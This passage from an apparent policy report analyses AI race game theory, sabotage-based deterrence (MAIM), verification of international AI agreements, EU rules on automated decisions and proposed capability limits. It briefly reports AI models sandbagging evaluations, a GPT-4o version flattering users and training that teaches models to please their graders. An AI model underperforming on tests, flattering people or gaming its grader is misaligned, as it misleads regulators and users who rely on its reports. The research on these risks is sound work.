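Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, it is more likely to cause a disaster. The two effects balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

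s = µ / (en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The table applies the model's formulas with µ set at 2, which means that the largest possible difference in capability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
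| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because a team that will probably lose anyway has little to lose by taking risks. Enmity also makes it more dangerous, because teams will risk more to stop a rival they dislike from winning. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader has to take enough risk that the runner-up would gain nothing by taking more. Its safety level is then its lead divided by the level of enmity. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster, while one that is a full point ahead can take every precaution.

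Adding teams does not always raise the risk. With µ at 5, enmity at 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others.

Enmity in this model is a team's belief about how bad a rival's victory would be. Suppose that five teams, none of which knows its own capability or its rivals', all think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, when it would really be only half as bad. Their mistake raises the risk of disaster from 20 per cent to 60, although the prize is the same.

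The percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes that teams agree about the danger and that every gain in safety slows a team down. The second assumption doesn't hold for research that makes a product both safer and better. Still, there is some evidence that developers behave this way. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy allowing them to relax safeguards if competitors did. Outside testing before a release lasted between a few days and a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

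Better testing methods could explain some of this. Brundage replies that, in that case, companies would have fixed more of the known faults before release, but OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. The companies were also competing for customers, so we can infer little from their haste about how much a belief in decisive advantage contributed to it.

### When a pause is in a state's own interest

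Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when two self-interested states would stop racing towards superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses. The result depends on four quantities: how far one state is ahead (the capability gap), how much of the prize goes to the winner (*W*, from 0 to 1), how bad it would be to lose control (*C*), and how uncertain the technology is (σ). A safe win is worth 1, so a *C* of 3 means losing control is three times as bad as winning safely is good.

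Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, and that one that wins after pausing never does. The 15 per cent figure is their judgement after looking at surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction is often about 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers in one large survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

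Four situations can result.

| Situation | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it |
| Safe harmony | Both pause, because racing is too dangerous to be worth it |

If its rival pauses, a state will pause too when

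C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × p − 1

where *p* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A similar formula gives the higher value of *C* at which a state pauses even though its rival races. For two evenly matched states, Roussel and colleagues' formulas give these thresholds.

| Assumptions | Both race if *C* is below | Trust situation | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
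| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | 5.9 |

A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, so here too much of the difficulty comes from the belief that the winner takes everything. Uncertainty also helps, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed. A capability gap can create a different problem. With *C* at 3 and the assumptions in the first row, evenly matched states need only trust each other to pause. If one state has an 88 per cent chance of winning, it pauses whatever the other does, and the other races.

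These thresholds look low to anyone who thinks that losing control could mean extinction. But the model ties the speed a state gains by racing to the safety it gives up, so it leaves out the kind of government most likely to race, one that expects racing to be both fast and fairly safe. Keeping the first row's speed advantage but lowering the perceived risk to 1 per cent raises the threshold for a mutual pause from 1.6 to about 38.

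The model's treatment of a pause is also optimistic. In the model, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence, with no risk. A real moratorium could delay the benefits for decades and still leave some danger at the end.

Roussel and colleagues accept that there is little room for a moratorium today, but think governments increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite open letters, polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. Much of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked one of their main examples, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, in January 2025.

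### When the size of the disaster drops out

In Roussel's model, a worse disaster gives states more reason to stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two rivals are racing to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I*, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the first to deploy wins a prize worth *V* and the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both suffer a loss of *D*. On average they receive:

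Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Take *V* = 10, *I* = 1, π = 0.8 and *D* = 100. The leader expects −13 and the follower −20. If the disaster is ten times worse, the leader expects −193 and the follower −200. Leading is better by 7 in both cases, so both countries want to deploy first even though deployment does more harm than good. Tan calls the range of prize values where this happens the "suicide region". It runs from 1.25 to about 26 in the first case and from 1.25 to about 251 in the second, so a worse disaster widens it.

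The follower's line assumes that somebody deploys now, so a country that waits leaves the decision to its rival and does nothing to lower the risk. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds its fire usually survives.

To test the assumption, suppose that when one country waits, the other deploys only with probability *q*, and that both get 0 if neither deploys. Waiting is then worth −*q*(1 − π)*D*, and deploying is better only if

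πV − I > (1 − q)(1 − π)D

The size of the disaster matters again. A country should deploy only if it is more than 65 per cent sure that its rival would do so anyway when *D* is 100, and more than 96.5 per cent sure when *D* is 1,000. Tan's result is the special case in which *q* equals 1, so it shows that a shared disaster doesn't deter a country that is certain its rival will go ahead.

That certainty is hard to justify while neither country has a system ready to deploy. Tan accepts that if reliable monitoring showed the rival was far from finishing, the leader could wait and work on safety. But if monitoring showed that the rival was about to finish, a country might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan also expects a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. But such a disaster could slow it if it made each government less sure that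 the other would go ahead.

The disaster also no longer cancels out if one country is more careful than the other. Suppose a country in the first example believes its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. Its advantage from going first rises from 7 to 17. Tan calls the extra 10 a "saviour premium". The premium grows with the size of the disaster, so the people most worried about AI may feel the strongest duty to win. If the country thought its rival's system was 90 per cent safe, it would do better to let the rival win. Both rivals can believe they are the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong.

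Tan suggests promising the loser part of the prize. In the first example, the loser's share would have to be about 49 per cent for both countries to wait as long as their joint interest requires. A country that expects to dominate the world is unlikely to promise nearly half of the prize to its rival, and the loser would have little means of collecting it.

### Reasons for racing that are also reasons against it

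Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of the case for racing but argue that those premises count against racing. Someone who wants the United States to race must believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If so, rivals have good reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. The same premises also raise the dangers of losing control of a system developed in haste and of a few people seizing power at home.

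They see three ways for a racing country to escape the danger of war. Its rivals might not know what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the country would have no need to race either. It might keep its project secret, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or its rivals might think they could still win, in which case the race is too close for anyone to spare time for safety.

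Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than one in nine. They therefore think an agreement could work even if inspectors sometimes missed a violation.

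The one-in-nine threshold is low because Katzke and Futerman assign a low value to racing alone. They think even the winner would probably face war, loss of control or tyranny at home. A government that rates those dangers lower would assign a higher value. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would not race before holding back itself. If it were worth 11, each state would do better to race whatever the other did, which is the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing often have in mind.

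They also show how a cautious state could still decide to race. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it otherwise. If it thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, it will go ahead.

### The case for winning first

Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for an American victory. He argues that if superintelligence brings complete dominance, democracies can't risk letting an authoritarian state get it first, and that a comfortable lead would give them time to make it safe. According to Katzke and Futerman, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI in 2024. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that year that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military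 superiority".

Part of this argument is sound. A country that stops on its own can't make its rivals stop, and it matters whether the winner has courts and elections. The model by Armstrong and colleagues also supports the claim about time, because a leader that is far enough ahead takes full precautions. But this helps only if the leader knows how far ahead it is and is willing to use the lead for safety. If the prize is as Aschenbrenner describes it, the leader has a reason not to, since a delay of a few months could lose it everything. Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months for Chinese models, which doesn't leave much time for safety work.

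A large lead also gives the follower more reason to interfere. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence assumes China would accept permanent inferiority or a global disaster without trying to prevent either.

### Would faster progress be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in her chapter of the volume she wrote with colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. States that can't distinguish defensive preparations from offensive ones tend to assume the worst. Between 1945 and 1962, similar uncertainty about nuclear forces contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten this period, as long as governments could observe one another's test results and use of computing power.

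Kreps also thinks AGI could make crises less dangerous once it arrives. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would look to the other side. If rivals ran similar simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals makes teams less careful, which seems to contradict Kreps. But they studied accidents and she is concerned with wars that start by mistake, so both could be right. Publishing test results might reassure generals but also push laboratories to cut their safety checks.

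Kreps's case is weak where it relies on states being open about their progress. She acknowledges that a state can end up worse off if it reveals its progress while its rival hides, and that China might prefer secrecy. A race gives every competitor more to hide, and speed without openness could leave governments just as uncertain about their rivals, with less time to correct a mistake. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, but many researchers now expect it within ten. If they are right, the dangerous period will be short whatever governments choose, so the case for shortening it further is weaker.

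### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Much of the argument for an American race depends on what China intends, and the public evidence is mixed. Some Chinese companies clearly want to build the most advanced systems. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than US$53 billion of investment. DeepSeek's founder has said the company's goal is AGI. But companies also talk this way to attract engineers and investors, and Alibaba's investment also pays for ordinary cloud computing.

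China's government seems more interested in putting AI to use than in building superintelligence. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and businesses would use AI, but did not make superintelligence a national goal. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr says most reports agree that Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual, consider adoption as important as having the most powerful model, and hope that open models will win China influence abroad.

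RAND distinguishes five races: to build AGI, to gain military power from AI, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the global AI market, and to manage AI's risks. On the public evidence, the Chinese government is competing hard to spread AI through its economy and the world market. It is less clear whether the government is racing to build AGI. It might have a secret project, and it might be emphasising adoption because it can't buy enough advanced chips to race for AGI. Its priorities could also change quickly if Chinese companies took the lead.

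The United States could lose a lead it cared about if it wrongly assumed that China was holding back. But if it wrongly assumed that China was racing to build advanced AI, it might start a national project that persuaded China to race too. American officials would then take China's response as proof that they had been right, and might never learn that they had helped to cause it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

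A country that fears losing can try to stop its rival instead of outrunning it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect others to sabotage the attempt. They think rivals would be tempted to do this anyway, and that clear rules and warnings would make the sabotage less dangerous.

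The state first uses spies, satellites and hackers to look for signs that a rival is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. It then warns the rival what it will do if the work continues. If the warning fails, it can take increasingly serious actions. An insider might tamper with training data, or hackers might secretly spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power supplies, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

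Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage would work because data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is poor, and a few suppliers make the most advanced chips. Under MAIM, the saboteur acts before the rival succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. The threat of sabotage can therefore work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

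*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also suggests that rivals could end up sabotaging each other. In its game-theoretic model of a single round between the United States and China, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each side does best by sabotaging the other. Repeating the game or adding the chance of a preemptive strike makes the outcome worse, while adding dangers that both countries share, such as misaligned AI, can make cooperation possible.

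### Is the threat believable?

Mazarr and other RAND researchers argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja describe relies more on hacking and cutting off supplies, which wouldn't require hitting every site. The AI Security Institute's results of December 2026 suggest that hacking is getting easier. But a victim of secret sabotage may blame a software fault and miss the warning. Open sabotage would make the warning clear, but it is more likely to start a war.

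RAND also objects that losing the project to sabotage is no worse than giving it up. If sabotage would succeed 60 per cent of the time, a state that carries on still has a 40 per cent chance of winning, while one that stops has none. The threat can therefore deter only by adding further losses, such as wasted money or a wider conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still be useful against a determined state, which would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous research methods. If it refused all talks and fortified its data centres, others would also learn what it intended.

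It is also unclear when a state would attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the proposal falls short of the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clear red line and a credible threat. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single step would justify a war. Each side would watch the other nervously for signs of a breakthrough, and faulty intelligence reports could lead one to attack a harmless project.

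Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a usable red line and that going from there to superintelligence would probably take months or years, which leaves time to act. They add that red lines needn't be exact. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. They also say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring.

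That last reply is fair, but the one about red lines is less convincing. Everyone can see a blackout, but few outsiders could tell whether people still direct a laboratory's research. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that AI takes over research gradually, and even METR's readers couldn't see most of the evidence. A government might act too late if it waited for proof of full automation, or start the war it hoped to prevent if it acted on suspicion.

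It is also uncertain whether a country that was behind would choose sabotage. Delaney starts *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* by asking whether China expects an American superintelligence to leave it powerless. If Mazarr is right about Chinese views, China mostly doesn't expect this. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that China could probably steal the leading model and could protect its nuclear forces. Both options look safer than attacking data centres in Virginia or Texas.

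### Riding out the transition

In a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons. The idea comes from the Cold War, when both superpowers felt less pressure to strike first because their forces could survive an attack.

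Mazarr's version adds a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He would also spread out and protect data centres, prepare the public for disruption and keep American AI close enough to the front that nobody panics about falling behind.

Resilience would weaken the belief that drives the race. A government confident of surviving a rival's breakthrough has less reason to cut safety tests or attack a data centre. Its defences would also help against terrorists and criminals, whoever builds AGI first. But the strategy works only if AI progress is slow enough for defences to keep up. It would leave the United States unprepared for a rival's superintelligence that could overcome those defences within weeks.

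The two strategies also conflict over data centres. MAIM depends on them staying vulnerable so that rivals can stop a dangerous project, and Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy fortification as a warning sign. Frelinger and Mueller want to make AI infrastructure more resilient so that attacking it isn't worthwhile. Greater resilience would probably make war less likely, but it would also make a data centre harder for outsiders to shut down if a developer lost control of its system.

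## Why such systems are hard to regulate

Rival governments would have less reason to sabotage each other's AI projects if they could agree on rules and check that everyone followed them. But regulation is difficult even for a government that regulates only its own companies, because it has to define which systems the rules cover, find out what those systems can do, and update the rules as the technology changes.

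### Which systems to cover

Nobody knows how dangerous a model is until someone has built and tested it, so a law can't simply apply to dangerous AI. Governments have instead set thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model, which developers can work out in advance. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

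These thresholds age quickly, because better software needs fewer operations to reach the same result. If the efficiency of AI software doubles every *h* months, the training needed for a fixed level of capability after *t* months is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Sytsma's starting estimate in the RAND model was that the computation needed to match a given model halves every six months (*h*). At that rate, two years after one developer trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, another can match it with a sixteenth as many, or about 6 × 10²³, which is far below the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, the leading companies buy more chips, and their ordinary products pass the threshold too.

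Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests updating the computing-power threshold to keep covering high-risk development. In this example, the threshold would have to fall fourfold every year, and the regulator would soon be supervising universities and small firms. It seems better to use computing power only to decide which models to examine more closely, and to use tests to decide which rules apply. The AI Act partly takes this approach, since the European Commission can change the threshold and also designate a model that falls below it.

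### Measuring what a model can do

Tests of AI models can mislead regulators. A developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass, and a model may score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Keeping the questions secret helps more with the first problem than the second. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that a rule can be perfectly enforceable and still miss its purpose. An inspector might prove that a model scored below the legal limit on a test of weapons knowledge, even though the test poorly predicted whether the model would help a terrorist.

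Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations, does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. By contrast, nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out.

A regulator can still require things it can observe, such as test records, failure reports and a working way to shut the system down. Aviation authorities also depend heavily on tests and accident reports, but they have the advantage that engineers understand why an aircraft flies.

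### Laws that take years

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The Act's main rules for high-risk uses will now apply from December 2027, 80 months after the proposal. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, the slower of its two estimates, it grows by a factor of 2^(80/7), or about 2,750, in that period.

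A common approach is to put the aims in the law and leave the technical details to bodies that can revise them quickly. The EU did this, but the standards meant to show companies how to comply were not ready in time, which was a main reason the EU postponed the rules.

Baker notes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors started with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a country. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. A modest inspection system for AI, with the legal power to expand, might therefore be worth more than an ambitious draft treaty, although the nuclear systems had decades to grow.

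Rohde thinks that no rule written in advance can govern systems that make thousands of decisions before anyone reviews them. Rohde wants overseers to monitor a system while it runs, checking for gradual drift as well as single violations. That would suit a hospital or a bank, but people couldn't keep up with the system, so another AI system would have to do most of the monitoring.

### Models that anyone can copy

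A regulator can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model, because thousands of people may already have copies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) reports that training one of the largest models took tens of thousands of advanced chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas someone can modify a published one on ordinary consumer hardware for a few thousand dollars. The modifications can include removing its safety training.

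The best time to act is therefore before a model's weights are published, while one developer still controls them and can test them. After that, governments can only prepare for what the model makes possible. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which gives some idea of how much warning governments would get. If a closed model is good at breaking into hospital networks, hospitals have perhaps four months to secure theirs before an open-weight model can do the same.

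A ban on publishing the strongest models would have its own drawbacks. Outside researchers can study an open-weight model in ways a company might not allow, and a country that runs its own copy doesn't depend on a foreign supplier. Many of the strongest open-weight models are also Chinese, so an American or European ban would mostly fail to bind the main developers of these models.

### Civilian and military AI look alike

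Governments have controlled some dual-use technologies, which serve both civilian and military purposes. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that arms control depends on whether inspectors can distinguish military uses from civilian ones without learning the inspected country's other secrets.

Nuclear technology meets both conditions fairly well. It occupies a small corner of the economy, and an inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. AI meets neither condition. Software that plans deliveries for a supermarket can plan them for an army, and a network of farm drones needs only small changes to search for enemy soldiers. To find out what a system was for, inspectors would have to see its code, its training data and how its owner used it. That could expose the country's military weaknesses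 and its companies' trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control, where states are better off hiding what they have and continuing to build.

They think governments could still choose to make military AI recognisable, as happened with rockets. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened silos to survive an attack, while civilian agencies used liquid-fuelled rockets, kept above ground, to carry heavier loads. Outsiders could then easily tell them apart. Military AI could similarly run on special chips or isolated networks, carry a watermark that inspectors can check, and keep a record of its reasoning that people can audit.

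An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set these standards and deny advanced military AI to anyone who ignored them. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons, as the American chemical industry did when it took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Exclusion from regulated markets could have cost that industry US$600 million a year.

A watermark identifies a military system only if its owner admits that the system is military. A government that wanted to cheat would leave it out, so inspectors would still have to read the code. Vaynman and Volpe also accept that the cartel needs conditions in which no state can keep a secret advantage for long, cheating brings only a limited gain, and the first state with AGI cannot use it to eliminate its rivals. A government that believes in a decisive strategic advantage would deny that these conditions hold, so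 the cartel would work best among states that no longer believe in one.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about regulating superintelligence in particular. They argue that a project to build it would look different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy, so outsiders could check compliance with an agreement not to start one. This seems right for a separate government laboratory but wrong if superintelligence is developed from commercial models, because a company could build it in the same data centres that serve its customers.

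### Fear that rivals will cheat

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that governments may refuse to bind their own companies unless they can see rivals doing the same. Dario Amodei, quoted in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, would like AI to arrive more slowly but says an enforceable agreement is very hard to reach with adversaries who are building the same technology at a similar pace. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools such an agreement would need.

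*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility that the United States could manage without an agreement for a while. If export controls on chips and very strong security preserved its lead, domestic rules would cover the most advanced work. But Chinese models are only months behind, so this would give the United States little time.

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others comply. The Baruch Plan failed partly because neither side would go first without verification. For AI, Harack and colleagues would start with advanced chips, because they are physical objects and AI runs much worse on other hardware, while data and software are easy to hide.

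Inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. A few companies make the most advanced ones, so governments could track sales and require owners to declare locations. Satellite images and records of electricity supply would help reveal large undeclared data centres. Small ones are harder to find, and Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to divide training among many of them with little loss of efficiency. The best consumer graphics chips are also nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

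The next step is to compare what the chips could have done with what their owner says they did. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, it can perform

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁵

operations, enough to train a model at the EU's threshold. If the declared work accounts for 90 per cent of this, the rest may be idle time or a secret project. Ten months of the same discrepancy would be enough to train a second model. Power meters could narrow the doubt, since busy chips use more electricity, but Baker and colleagues say that researchers still have to work out how much power an honest job should use.

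Inspectors would also have to visit data centres to count the chips and look for tampering. Governments have accepted more intrusive measures. Nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Baker estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

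The hardest part is confirming what the chips ran without giving away the model. Harack and colleagues propose that a chip or a device on the network produce a cryptographic commitment while the work runs. This is a short string of characters calculated from the code and data. The string doesn't reveal the data, and the owner can't swap the data later without producing a different string.

The owner then takes the data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. A computer there recalculates the string to confirm that these are the original data, runs the other side's tests on them and releases only the results. The tests also stay secret, so the owner can't prepare the model for them.

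Parts of this exist, such as confidential computing, which lets people run agreed calculations on data they can't see and is available on recent Nvidia chips. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks the method is good enough for commercial models today but would not trust it with state secrets if the United States or China made a serious effort to break it. Building new security features into chips would take years. Developing separate devices that attach to the network might take only months of concentrated work, though their cost and reliability at scale are unknown.

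All these checks apply only to data centres that inspectors know about. According to Baker, the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures. Baker also notes that an earlier system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly missed secret ones, and that Iraq nearly built a bomb despite inspections. Baker and colleagues would therefore also use whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. These methods need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

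| Step | How inspectors could do it | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the chips | Sales records, declarations, satellite images | Fairly well for large sites, poorly for small ones |
| Account for computing power | Compare capacity with declared work, using power meters and network devices | Not reliably |
| Inspect data centres | Visits, cameras, checks for tampering | Nuclear inspections offer methods to adapt, but governments would have to grant access |
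| Confirm what the chips ran | Cryptographic commitments and tests in a neutral data centre | In pilots with commercial models, not for state secrets |
| Find undeclared sites | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Available, but of uncertain reliability |

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that governments could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a common goal, but not rules about what data centres compute. They thought five years of serious effort could make such rules verifiable, though verification would remain limited for AI inside weapons. If Amodei is right, AI could reach the level he worries about in one or two years, before that work is finished.

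An agreement can work without perfect verification. If three independent methods each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But the methods may not be independent. A secret site has no inspectors' sensors, and its owner will have chosen staff who are unlikely to report it.

### European law on delegated decisions

Rules about who makes a particular decision are easier to enforce, because the person who loses can complain. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions apply where a contract requires the automated decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people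 can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

Because of the word "solely", an organisation might seem able to escape the rule by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

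The ruling covers decisions delegated in practice as well as those delegated formally, but it doesn't settle how strongly a lender may rely on a score, or how a rejected applicant could prove that nobody really considered the case. If staff overrule the computer in 3 per cent of cases, they may be checking carefully and finding that it is usually right, or they may hardly be checking at all.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems used for hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and courts. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

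In terms of the four degrees of delegation, Article 14 requires a usable override but not approval of each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article doesn't specify how many cases one person may oversee or how long a review should take, and an override achieves little when reviewers have no time to use it.

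The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and its list of high-risk uses does not include AI research. The hypothetical defence ministry could therefore have dropped all its approvals without breaking the Act.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. For now, the main protection for someone an algorithm has turned down is Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

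### Limits that companies propose

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

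OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, meaning that its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

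Perplexity has an advantage over a count of training operations, because it also falls when better software makes training more efficient. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers it for this reason. Four days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls perplexity an excellent research tool but doubts that it would work as the basis for a limit.

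The figure describes a model after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes current models capable. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily manipulate it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. That could make matters worse, because Højmark and colleagues found evidence that such training can teach a model to please its grader.

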